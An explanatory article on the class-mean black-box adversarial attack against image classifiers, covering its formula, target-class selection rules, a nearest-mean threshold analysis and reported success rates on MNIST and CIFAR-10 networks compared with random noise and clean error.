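# Black-box attacks on image classifiers built from class means, and how the dataset affects their success

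## What is a black-box attack, and how is its success measured?

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong output. For an image classifier, the alteration is a faint pattern spread over the pixels, so a person still sees a dog but the classifier returns "bird". A black-box attack produces such an image without access to the classifier's architecture, its learned parameters or the gradients computed from them.

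The class-mean attack never queries the classifier, whereas some black-box attacks query it thousands of times per image. The attacker averages the available images of each class and shifts an image along the difference between two of those averages. *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017) used this method as a baseline for a more elaborate attack. It often fooled classifiers of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) but rarely fooled classifiers of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). This difference may not be due to the dataset alone, because the MNIST attacks could change each pixel by much more and the CIFAR-10 classifiers made far more mistakes on unmodified images.

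### From pixels to a label

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Call the list $x$. A classifier is a function that takes $x$ and computes one score for each of its $K$ classes. These raw scores, $\phi_1(x), \ldots, \phi_K(x)$, are the logits. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{\phi_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\phi_j(x)}}$$

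Most people read these numbers as probabilities. The predicted label $f(x)$ is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. The logarithm of $p_i(x)$ equals $\phi_i(x)$ minus a term that is the same for every class, so subtracting the logarithms of two probabilities gives the exact difference between their logits. Anyone who can read the full list of probabilities can therefore work with logits too.

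Every possible image is a point in a space with 784 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Between classes $i$ and $j$, the boundary consists of the points where $\phi_i(x) = \phi_j(x)$ and no other logit is higher. A short step along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, changes $\phi_i - \phi_j$ as fast as possible, while a short step at right angles to the normal barely changes it. So a small perturbation changes the label when a boundary is close by and the perturbation moves the image far enough along that boundary's normal. An attacker without the gradients can't calculate this direction and has to measure or guess it.

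### What the attacker can see

In its 2025 taxonomy, the US standards institute NIST describes a white-box attacker as having full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge but may be able to send queries, each of which submits one image to the classifier and reads its output. For attackers who can send queries, the kind of output they receive makes a large difference.

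In a zero-query attack, the attacker cannot query the classifier and so gets no feedback before submitting the final image. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, gives the example of someone who writes malware to evade a victim's detector but has no way to test it on that detector. The attacker can add random noise or use data that resembles the classifier's training data. With enough of this data, the attacker can train their own classifier, called a surrogate model, and compute adversarial examples against it in the hope that they also fool the target classifier. The class-mean attack uses the same kind of data but does not require training a surrogate.

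Many commercial services answer queries, and some return scores. Clarifai, for instance, offered a content-moderation classifier that returned a confidence for each of five categories. In a score-based attack, the attacker changes the image slightly, observes how the scores change, and adjusts the image accordingly. Other services report scores only for the few most likely classes, which gives the attacker less information.

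The most restrictive kind of query returns only the predicted label, as when a face-recognition system reports a match or no match. In a label-only attack (also called "decision-based" or "hard-label"), the attacker learns only which side of a decision boundary each image is on.

*Back in Black* (Mahmood, Mahmood and colleagues, 2021) sorts attacks along similar lines, but has a separate category for transfer attacks, which use a surrogate. Some transfer attacks are not zero-query. In the original version, the attacker queried the classifier to label the surrogate's training data.

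Whether the class-mean attack counts as black-box depends on the definition. NIST lists access to data distributed like the training data among the usual assumptions of *grey-box* attacks, and class means require such data. Bhagoji and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker never interacts with the classifier. Suya and colleagues probably offer the clearest treatment. They record, separately from the label, how closely the attacker's data match the training distribution and whether there are enough of them to train a useful model. Under that scheme, the class-mean attack needs no queries. It does need closely matching data, but not necessarily much, since computing an average takes fewer images than training a neural network.

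### What counts as success, and how far the pixels may move

An untargeted attack on an image with true class $y$ succeeds if the attacked image $x'$ gets any wrong label, meaning $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds if $f(x') = T$ for one wrong class $T$ fixed in advance. Bhagoji and colleagues drew $T$ at random from the nine wrong classes for each image.

Neither goal means much without a limit on the change, since an attacker with no limit could simply replace the dog with a bird. The usual limit is on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value:

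$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \leq \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. An L2 limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest don't change. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the difference between two logits by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of that difference. The $\delta$ that increases this difference most under an L2 limit points along $g$, while the best $\delta$ under an L∞ limit moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of $g$ at that pixel. Many L∞ attacks, including the class-mean attack, therefore keep only the signs of the direction they use.

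### Three datasets and two scales

MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in ten classes. Each image is greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed how the dataset was made. Its makers took digits from an older NIST collection, scaled each to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and used its centre of gravity to centre it in the 28-by-28 frame. A rounding error left the average digit half a pixel off centre. Training on correctly centred digits substantially worsens performance on the standard test set, which suggests that classifiers come to depend on the position of the strokes to within a fraction of a pixel.

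CIFAR-10 also has ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). It has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, taken from a larger collection known as 80 million tiny images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). With red, green and blue values for each pixel, an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The images come from the web, according to the UCI dataset repository. The objects in them are not aligned, so a horse may face left or right, fill the frame or stand at a distance, on grass or against the sky.

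The version of ImageNet that most attack papers use has 1,000 classes and over a million photographs of varying sizes. Researchers usually rescale each photograph and crop a square from it, often 224 by 224 pixels, which gives about 150,000 numbers per image. This makes the images the same size but doesn't align the objects in them.

Budgets for MNIST and CIFAR-10 use different units. Bhagoji and colleagues report their main MNIST results at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and their main CIFAR-10 results at $\varepsilon = 8$, with pixel values between 0 and 255. On the MNIST scale, the CIFAR-10 budget is $8/255$, or about 0.031, which is just over a tenth of the MNIST budget. Their largest CIFAR-10 budget, 28, is about 0.11 on that scale.

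MNIST attacks are allowed larger changes than CIFAR-10 attacks because MNIST digits are mostly bright strokes on a black background. After a change of 0.3, a white stroke is still at 0.7 or above and the background at 0.3 or below, so a person can read the digit. The same change would ruin the shading of a small photograph. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey, so the MNIST experiments stop at 0.4. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 success rates therefore come from attacks of very different size as well as from different datasets.

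### Counting successes

The success rate is the share of attacked images whose label meets the attacker's goal. For an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts, including on images the classifier would mislabel without the attack. An untargeted attack that changes nothing therefore has a success rate equal to the clean error, which is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier mislabels.

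Suppose a classifier mislabels 8% of unaltered images and a paper reports a success rate of 9%. The attack has achieved almost nothing: accuracy has gone from 92% to 91%. To see what happened to individual images, let $e$ be the clean error, $s$ the reported success rate, $a$ the share of correctly classified images that the attack spoils, and $r$ the share of already mislabelled images that it happens to put right. Then

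$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,(1-r)$$

If the attack repairs no mistakes, $a$ is $0.01/0.92$, or about 1.1%. If it repairs a quarter of them, $a$ rises to 3.3%. We cannot tell which happened from the reported 9% alone. The correction hardly matters when the reported rate is high. With the same classifier and a reported rate of 90%, $a$ is about 89% if the attack repairs nothing. Clean error is therefore a problem when interpreting weak attacks, such as the class-mean attack on CIFAR-10.

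Clean error rates varied widely in the 2017 experiments. Three of the four MNIST classifiers mislabelled under 1% of test images, and the fourth mislabelled 2.8%. On CIFAR-10, the error rates were 5.6% and 7.6% for two deep residual networks and 18.6% for a simple convolutional network. A reported success rate of 10% would be due almost entirely to the attack on most of the MNIST classifiers, but on the simple CIFAR-10 network it would mean that the perturbation had reduced the error rate.

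Before any attack, the targeted success rate is lower than the untargeted one. If $T$ is chosen at random from the nine wrong classes, an image that the classifier already mislabels has a one-in-nine chance of being labeled $T$, so a clean error of 8% gives a targeted success rate of about 0.9%.

Sample size matters for gaps this small. Bhagoji and colleagues tested their single-step attacks on all 10,000 MNIST test images but on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They tested their iterative attacks on 1,000 MNIST images and 100 CIFAR-10 images. By the standard formula that Yadav and Bottou use for error rates, a 9% error rate measured on 1,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way, which is more than the gap between 8% and 9%. Measuring the clean error on the same 1,000 images would make a small effect much easier to detect. If the attack then caused ten new errors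 and corrected none, that would be enough to show a real effect, though still a tiny one.

A simpler remedy is to count only images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. Bhagoji and colleagues note in an appendix that this gives similar results for classifiers with high accuracy, which is fair for MNIST but less so for a network with an 18.6% clean error. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calculates its untargeted success rate over correctly classified images, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) does the same and reports the clean accuracy separately. Multiplying the clean accuracy by one minus the success rate gives the accuracy under attack. The restriction also removes an ambiguity over whether "success" means a label that differs from the true one or from the classifier's earlier answer, since the two are the same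 for correctly classified images.

Whichever rate a paper uses, readers also need the classifier's clean accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, lists clean accuracy among the items whose omission can invalidate a result. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) reports both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack for every classifier it tests.

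The other standard measure is the number of queries per image. Queries can cost money, run into rate limits or arouse suspicion. NIST calls reducing their number the primary challenge in black-box settings and reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. The class-mean attack makes no queries, but it needs the data. Success depends on both the budget and the number of queries, so *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* plots it as a curve against each, arguing that results at a few chosen budgets can mislead.

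Clean error matters most when the classifier has a defence. The most common defence in these experiments is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the current classifier during training and adds the attacked images, with their correct labels, to the training data. In the 2017 experiments, half of each batch of 128 images was clean and half was attacked. The standard version made the attacked images with a single gradient step, the "ensemble" version made some of them using other networks, and the "iterative" version used many small gradient steps. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. It did not on MNIST, but the iterative version lowered the clean accuracy of one CIFAR-10 residual network from 92.4% to 79.1%. Its clean error was then 20.9%, so an untargeted attack with a reported success rate of 21% against that network may have had no effect.

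## How is a perturbation built from class means, and how is the target class chosen?

To mount the class-mean attack, an attacker needs some labelled images and a little arithmetic. With $n_c$ images of class $c$, the class mean is their pixel-by-pixel average:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i=1}^{n_c} x_i$$

The result is the same size as the images, so it can be viewed as a picture. The mean of the MNIST 7s is a blurred 7, bright where most writers put ink and grey where only some do.

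### From two averages to a perturbation

Suppose the image $x$ belongs to the original class $o$ and the attacker wants to push it towards the target class $t$. The procedure is:

1. Subtract the original class's mean from the target class's mean, which gives the difference $\Delta = \mu_t - \mu_o$.
2. Replace every entry of $\Delta$ with its sign: +1 if the entry is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero.
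3. Multiply these signs by the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ and add them to the image.
4. Clip the result, so that any pixel value outside the valid range returns to the nearest valid value.

Bhagoji and colleagues write the first three steps as

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\mu_t - \mu_o)$$

The attack brightens a pixel by $\varepsilon$ if that pixel is brighter on average in the target class, and darkens it by $\varepsilon$ if it is darker. In a colour image, it does this separately for the red, green and blue values.

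Taking signs throws away a lot of information. A pixel where the two means differ by 0.6 moves exactly as far as a pixel where they differ by 0.001. That suits an L∞ limit but would waste an L2 budget, so the L2 version keeps the proportions of $\Delta$ and only rescales its length:

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \frac{\mu_t - \mu_o}{\|\mu_t - \mu_o\|_2}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The code that Bhagoji, He and colleagues released runs the attack on MNIST with L∞ budgets up to 0.5 and L2 budgets up to 9.0, but their published comparisons use L∞.

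Neither L2 nor L∞ is obviously the right norm for images. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, prefer L2 because L∞ assigns the same size to a change in one corner pixel as to the same change in every pixel, although a person would see the two very differently. They add that the choice matters little in practice, except that it determines the direction in which the attacker moves. That exception is important for the class-mean attack because the attacker has only a direction to use.

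### What the attacker needs, and what stays the same from image to image

According to Bhagoji and colleagues, partial access to the training or test set is enough. The attacker also has to know the image's original class, which a person can usually tell by looking.

The closer together two class means are, the more images the attacker needs to get the sign of their difference right. Suppose the value of a pixel varies within each class with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 images per class, the standard error of the difference between two means is about 0.035, so the attacker will almost always get the sign right where the true means differ by more than 0.07. With the 5,000 training images per class in CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.01 is enough. The remaining errors are at pixels where the two class means are nearly equal, and they matter only if the classifier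 is sensitive to those pixels, as a neural network may be.

The perturbation depends on the original and target classes but not on the image $x$, so every 7 that the attacker pushes towards 3 gets the same pattern before clipping. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs of original and target. Swapping the two classes only reverses the pattern's signs, so an attacker needs just 45 patterns and their negatives for any image in the dataset.

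The closest white-box relative of this attack is the fast gradient sign method, which has the same form but takes its signs from the classifier. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, the later conference version of the 2017 work, Bhagoji, He and colleagues write its untargeted form as

$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(x, y))$$

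where $\ell$ is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier gets worse at assigning the true label $y$. Its gradient depends on the classifier and usually differs from one image to the next. The class-mean attack puts $\mu_t - \mu_o$ in its place, so it amounts to a guess that one fixed direction will serve for every image of a class and for every classifier.

Other attacks also reuse a fixed pattern. In *UPSET and ANGRI*, Sarkar, Mahbub and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network called UPSET to produce one perturbation per target class. The attacker can add this perturbation to any image from another class without knowing which class that is. But the training relies on the probabilities that one or more classifiers return for the perturbed images, whereas class means come from the data alone.

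### How much survives clipping

Bhagoji and colleagues leave clipping out of their formula, but it lowers the average L2 distance they report between original and attacked images. If every pixel of an MNIST image moved by the full 0.3, that distance would be $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. They report 5.6 for the class-mean attack and 6.1 for their other baseline, which adds $\varepsilon$ times the signs of random noise. Random noise almost never contains an exact zero, so the noise attack would move every pixel by 0.3 without clipping, and clipping must account for its whole shortfall. Clipping has this effect because most of an MNIST image is black, and black pixels can't get darker.

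The class-mean attack loses a little more. One likely reason is that some pixels near the edge are black in every image of both classes, so the difference between the class means is zero there. Changing about 350 of the 784 pixels by 0.3 each, and leaving the rest unchanged, would produce the same distance of 5.6.

After clipping, the change is no longer the same for every image of a class pair. Where the target's mean is darker, the attack can fade a digit's stroke but has no effect on pixels that are already black. Where the target's mean is brighter, the attack adds grey to the black background.

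Clipping hardly affects the perturbation on CIFAR-10. Changing all 3,072 values by the full 8 would give a distance of 443.4, and the reported average for the untargeted attack is 440.5, so about 99% of the perturbation's squared length remains after clipping. Few values in these photographs are close enough to black or full brightness for a change of 8 to push them out of range.

### Where the idea comes from

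Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) introduced the attack in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* while studying why adversarial examples so often transfer from one classifier to another. One possible explanation is that some perturbations depend only on the data, so any classifier trained on that data is vulnerable to them. They used the difference between class means as a perturbation of this kind, which they call "model-agnostic".

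They start with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and define

$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_{+1} - \mu_{-1}\right), \qquad r = -\varepsilon \cdot y \cdot \frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

The factor $-y$ moves each image towards the other class. The factor of one half doesn't affect $r$, because dividing by $\|\delta\|_2$ cancels it, but it makes $\|\delta\|_2$ equal to half the distance between the class means. Tramèr and colleagues show that this is about how far the average image must move to be misclassified by an accurate linear classifier whose weights point broadly along $\delta$. They adapted this from a 2015 result by Alhussein Fawzi, Omar Fawzi and Pascal Frossard about perturbations along the classifier's own weights. An attacker without access to the classifier doesn't know those weights, so the attack uses the class means instead.

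Tramèr and colleagues used only the 3s and 7s of MNIST for their main test, with an L2 budget of 4. Spread evenly over the image, that would be a change of about 0.14 per pixel. All four kinds of classifier they tried mislabelled a good share of the attacked digits, which remained easy to read, though some showed a faint "ghost" of the other digit. The paper briefly extends the method to more than two classes by taking the difference between any two class means. For an image of class $i$ and a target class $j$, the L∞ version is $r = -\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\mu_i - \mu_j)$. Bhagoji and colleagues adopted this formula, with the minus sign moved inside the sign function. Tramèr and colleagues call $j$ "a chosen target class" and give no rule for choosing it.

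They also tried the attack on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps for training malware detectors. Each app was represented by 1,000 yes-or-no features, so they rounded the result to valid values instead of clipping it. The average of all malicious apps is probably not a possible app. Even so, changing fewer than 10 features per app on average lowered accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear classifier and 72% for a neural network. This suggests that the attack doesn't necessarily fail when a class mean looks meaningless, as it does on CIFAR-10, where averaging thousands of unaligned horse images gives a blur that barely resembles a horse.

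Tanay and Griffin had looked at the same difference the year before. They subtracted the average MNIST 7 from the average 3 and noticed that the result resembled the weights that linear classifiers learn for telling the two digits apart. A perturbation along those weights is plainly visible on MNIST and makes a 3 look a little more like a 7. They therefore found it hardly surprising that the perturbation fools a linear classifier, and concluded that it doesn't help to explain why deep networks fail on changes that people can't see. This is a fair point about explanation but a weaker objection to the attack, because people can still read the attacked digits and a classifier that gets them wrong has made a real mistake.

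### Two rules for the target class

The formula works for any target class, so the attacker needs some way of picking one. For an untargeted attack, Bhagoji and colleagues pick the class whose mean is closest to that of the original class:

$$t = \arg\min_{i \neq o} \|\mu_i - \mu_o\|_2$$

Presumably the reasoning is that if two class means are close together, the boundary between the classes is close as well. The general form of the rule allows any "appropriately chosen distance function", but the experiments all use Euclidean distance, including those with an L∞ budget.

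This rule chooses the target from the image's original class alone. If the mean of the 9s is closest to the mean of the 4s, the attack pushes every 4 towards 9, even a badly written 4 that already looks like a 6. An untargeted attack on a ten-class dataset therefore uses only ten perturbations. The 9s may not be pushed towards 4, because their closest class could be the 7s. The target only sets the direction of the push, so the untargeted attack still succeeds if the classifier labels a 4 pushed towards 9 as a 7.

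A real attacker in a targeted attack wants a particular label. In the experiments of Bhagoji and colleagues, a random draw from the nine wrong classes stands in for that choice. The targeted attack therefore differs from the untargeted one in two ways. The image has to receive one specific label, and the target class usually has a more distant mean, because the draw picks the closest class only one time in nine. Counting how often the untargeted attack produces the label $t$ that it aims for would help to separate the two effects.

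Some target classes may also be harder to reach for reasons that have little to do with distance. Sarkar and colleagues found that 0 and 1 were the hard targets for UPSET on MNIST. As they increased the penalty on visible changes, the network stopped producing perturbations for those two digits. Drawing targets at random gives a fair average because each class is equally likely to be drawn, but an attacker who could choose would avoid the hard ones. The same digits may not be hard targets for the class-mean attack, though, because a single UPSET perturbation has to work on images from all the other classes.

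Neither rule uses the classifier's outputs, though an attacker with query access could simply pick the class that the classifier ranks second.

### When the direction is exactly right

For one type of classifier, it is possible to work out exactly how large $\varepsilon$ must be. A nearest-mean classifier, also known as a nearest-centroid classifier, gives each image the label of the class whose mean is closest in Euclidean distance. It prefers $t$ to $o$ when $x$ is closer to $\mu_t$ than to $\mu_o$. Expanding the squared distances gives

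$$\|x - \mu_o\|_2^2 - \|x - \mu_t\|_2^2 = 2\,\Delta \cdot \left(x - \frac{\mu_o + \mu_t}{2}\right)$$

The left side is positive when $x$ is closer to $\mu_t$. The right side is zero on the flat surface that passes through the midpoint between the two means, perpendicular to $\Delta$. This surface is the decision boundary, and its normal is the direction that the class-mean attack uses. The gradient of the left side is $2\Delta$ everywhere, so an attacker with full access to this classifier would compute the same perturbation.

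Now take an image that is equal to the original class's mean, $x = \mu_o$, and apply the attack without clipping. The attacked image is $\mu_o + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta)$, and its offset from the midpoint is $-\Delta/2 + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta)$. Multiplying each entry of $\Delta$ by its own sign gives its absolute value, so $\Delta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\Delta)$ is the sum of the absolute differences, which is the L1 norm $\|\Delta\|_1$. The right side of the equation becomes

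$$2\left(-\frac{\|\Delta\|_2^2}{2} + \varepsilon\,\|\Delta\|_1\right)$$

This is positive, and the classifier prefers $t$ to $o$, once

$$\varepsilon > \frac{\|\Delta\|_2^2}{2\,\|\Delta\|_1}$$

The same steps for the L2 version give $\varepsilon > \|\Delta\|_2 / 2$. This threshold is half the distance between the means, consistent with Tramèr and colleagues' estimate for linear classifiers.

No other perturbation crosses this boundary with a smaller L∞ budget, because the attack already moves every useful pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the right direction. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use this fact from the defender's side, to guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter a label. Their classifiers compare an image with one or more stored examples, or prototypes, per class. For two prototypes $\mu_o$ and $\mu_t$ and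 any image $x$ on the side of $\mu_o$, the smallest L∞ change that reaches the boundary is

$$\frac{\|x - \mu_t\|_2^2 - \|x - \mu_o\|_2^2}{2\,\|\mu_t - \mu_o\|_1}$$

Setting $x = \mu_o$ gives the threshold above. For a change measured in L2, the L1 norm in the denominator becomes an L2 norm.

Voráček and Hein show that taking the valid pixel range into account can increase the smallest successful change, because some of the moves that the formula counts on are impossible. On MNIST, where the backgrounds are black, the formula will often underestimate the budget an attacker needs. For an untargeted attack on a nearest-mean classifier, the smallest budget is the lowest threshold among all the wrong classes. In a targeted attack, the image also has to end up closer to $\mu_t$ than to every other mean, so reaching the target's threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient.

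The threshold depends on how the difference between the means is spread over the pixels, as well as on the distance between them. If the whole difference sits in one pixel, then $\|\Delta\|_1 = \|\Delta\|_2$ and the attack needs $\varepsilon = \|\Delta\|_2/2$. If the means are the same Euclidean distance apart but the difference is spread evenly over $d$ pixels, $\|\Delta\|_1$ is $\sqrt{d}$ times as large and the attack needs only $\varepsilon = \|\Delta\|_2/(2\sqrt{d})$. For a difference spread over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the threshold is 28 times smaller than for one pixel. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once, so a difference spread over many pixels can be overcome with a smaller $\varepsilon$.

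Random signs do much worse against this classifier. They typically shift $\Delta \cdot x$ by about $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|_2$, compared with $\varepsilon\|\Delta\|_1$ for the class-mean attack, and half the time the shift is in the wrong direction.

### A four-pixel example

Because the L∞ threshold depends on how the difference is spread, the closest class in Euclidean distance does not always have the lowest threshold. In a four-pixel example, the original class has the mean $\mu_o = (0.9, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2)$, class A has the mean $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4)$, and class B has the mean $(0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2)$. The image under attack equals $\mu_o$.

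| | Towards class A | Towards class B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference $\Delta$ | (−0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2) | (0, 0, −0.4, 0) |
| Euclidean distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert_2$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Sum of absolute differences $\lVert\Delta\rVert_1$ | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Smallest L∞ budget | 0.36 / 2.0 = 0.18 | 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.20 |
| Smallest L2 budget | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Class B is closer, so the nearest-mean rule picks it, but class A needs a smaller L∞ budget. With $\varepsilon = 0.19$, only the attack towards A works. Pushing the image towards A gives $(0.71, 0.29, 0.5, 0.39)$. Its squared distance is 0.088 from A's mean and 0.108 from the original mean, so the classifier labels it A. Pushing the image towards B gives $(0.9, 0.1, 0.31, 0.2)$, which is still closer to the original mean (0.036) than to B's (0.044), so the label doesn't change. All the values stay between 0 and 1, so no clipping is needed.

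This is because B differs from the original class in only one pixel. That pixel alone has to change by 0.2, half of 0.4, while a perturbation towards A can use three pixels at once. Under an L2 limit, the nearest-mean rule chooses the right target for this image, because the L2 threshold is half the Euclidean distance.

An attacker with an L∞ budget could correct the rule without any more data by choosing the class with the smallest $\|\Delta\|_2^2/\|\Delta\|_1$. It is hard to say how often this would change the choice on real images. The corrected rule picks the more distant class only if its ratio $\|\Delta\|_1/\|\Delta\|_2$, which measures how widely the difference is spread, exceeds the nearer class's ratio by a larger factor than its distance exceeds the nearer class's distance. In the example, these factors are 1.67 and 1.5. Differences between real class means usually cover many pixels,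 so the ratio probably varies less from class to class than in the example, and the two rules should agree more often.

The individual image can matter more than either rule allows for. Suppose the image is $(0.9, 0.1, 0.35, 0.2)$, which differs from $\mu_o$ only in having a darker third pixel. Voráček and Hein's formula gives a threshold of 0.05 for B but still gives 0.18 for A, because A and the original class don't differ in the third pixel. B is now a much easier target than A. If the third pixel were 0.6, the threshold for B would be 0.30. An attacker could use the formula to choose a separate target for each image without any queries.

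All these thresholds assume that the classifier compares images with class means. Voráček and Hein note that classifiers based on pixel distances are not competitive on CIFAR-10, so an accurate CIFAR-10 classifier must work differently. Bhagoji and colleagues describe class-mean perturbations as far from optimal against deep networks. For a deep network, the class means provide only a guess at the normal to the decision boundary, and both the direction of the perturbation and the choice of target class depend on how good that guess is.

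## How often does the class-mean attack succeed on MNIST and CIFAR-10?

Bhagoji and colleagues ran the class-mean attack against seven neural networks that they trained in 2017, four on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10. It fooled the MNIST networks on 20% to 97% of images, depending on the network. On CIFAR-10 it barely raised the error rate, and random noise of the same size raised it more.

### Seven networks and a control

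The four MNIST networks, Models A to D, differ mainly in how they process the image. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image and applies the same calculation to every patch, whereas each unit in a fully connected layer uses the whole image. Models A and C have two convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer of 128 units. Model B has three convolutional layers and goes straight from them to the ten class scores. Model D has no convolutional layers, only four fully connected layers of 300 units each.

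Two of the three CIFAR-10 networks are residual networks, a deep convolutional design in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. Resnet-32 has 32 layers, and Resnet-28-10 has 28 much wider ones. Both came close to the best accuracy of the time. The third is a simple network with two convolutional layers.

Random noise is the control. It has the same budget as the class-mean attack and differs only in its pattern of increases and decreases. If an attacker can learn anything useful about a network from the class means, the class-mean attack should succeed more often than noise.

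The white-box fast gradient sign method is a second reference point. It takes its signs from the network's own gradient, so its success rate shows how often a well-chosen pattern can succeed with the same budget. The figures below are for the version with the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability.

The table gives untargeted success rates in per cent, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST and $\varepsilon = 8$ on CIFAR-10.

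| Network | Clean error | Random noise | Class-mean attack | One gradient step (white-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 0.8 | 8.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |
| MNIST, Model B | under 1 | 7.8 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| MNIST, Model C | under 1 | 4.1 | 20.2 | 67.9 |
| MNIST, Model D | 2.8 | 38.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet-32 | 7.6 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Resnet-28-10 | 5.6 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 86.4 |
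| CIFAR-10, simple network | 18.6 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 93.9 |

### Large differences among the MNIST networks

The class-mean attack succeeded 2.5 to 10 times as often as noise on the MNIST networks. Clean error and chance cannot explain this difference, because the clean error is at most 2.8% and the margin of error with 10,000 test images is at most one percentage point.

The class-mean attack, which needs only labelled digits, succeeded almost as often as a single gradient step against Models B and D, but less than a third as often against Model C. Model C isn't robust, though, since Bhagoji and colleagues fooled it on every image by repeating small gradient steps 40 times within the budget of 0.3.

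Model D, the most vulnerable of the four, is the only one without convolutional layers. Part of the attack's 97.1% success rate against it is probably due to general fragility, since noise alone fooled it on 38.5% of images. Noise of this size fooled Models A and B about equally often (8.5% and 7.8%), but the class-mean attack fooled B nearly twice as often as A, so B must be more sensitive to the particular direction between the class means.

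Tramèr and colleagues had found a similar spread earlier in 2017. In their test with 3s and 7s and an L2 budget of 4, a linear classifier mislabelled 61% of the attacked images, a fully connected network 57%, a quadratic classifier (which also uses products of pairs of pixels) 49% and a convolutional network 24%. All four mislabelled under 2% of the unaltered images. When they attacked all ten digits with an L∞ budget of 0.3, the same as in the later experiments, the error rate ranged from 34% for the convolutional network to 98% for the linear classifier. These figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones, because they may have chosen the target classes differently.

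Both sets of results suggest that convolutional layers help a network resist the attack. They are not enough on their own, because Model B has three of them and still mislabelled 81.5% of the attacked images. Filter size may also matter. In the first layer, Model C's filters cover 3 by 3 pixels, A's cover 5 by 5 and B's cover 8 by 8, while each unit in Model D covers the full 28 by 28. The success rate rises in that order. However, it also rises as the number of parameters falls, from 4.8 million in C to 3.4 million in A, 0.7 million in B and 0.5 million in D. With only one network of each design, we can't separate the two explanations, and either pattern could be a coincidence.

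This spread also makes any single success rate for MNIST misleading. The attack would look weak if tested only on Model C and nearly perfect if tested only on Model D.

### What is left on CIFAR-10 after subtracting the clean error

On CIFAR-10, the class-mean attack raises the error rate above the clean error by only 1.7 percentage points on Resnet-32, 1.1 on Resnet-28-10 and 1.7 on the simple network. The attack's rate is highest on the simple network, at 20.3%, only because that network mislabels 18.6% of images without an attack.

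These increases are close to the margin of error, which with 1,000 test images is about 1.8, 1.5 and 2.5 points for the three networks. The clean error rates are for the whole test set, so a sample with slightly harder images would produce the same increase without any attack. All three rates rose, which makes a small real effect more likely than not. However, if the same 1,000 images were used for all three networks, one sample of harder images could have raised all three rates.

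These increases are net of any mistakes that the attack corrected. If it corrected a quarter of each network's existing mistakes, which seems high, it caused errors on 3.9% of the images that Resnet-32 originally got right, 2.6% for Resnet-28-10 and 7.8% for the simple network. Even then, the attack fails on more than nine images out of ten.

On the two residual networks, noise added 11.8 and 11.5 points to the clean error, about ten points more than the class-mean attack added. That difference is far too large to be sampling error. It also isn't explained by noise changing the images more, since the two perturbations have almost the same average Euclidean length. On the simple network, noise added only 3.6 points, which is 1.9 more than the class-mean attack added, and that difference could be chance.

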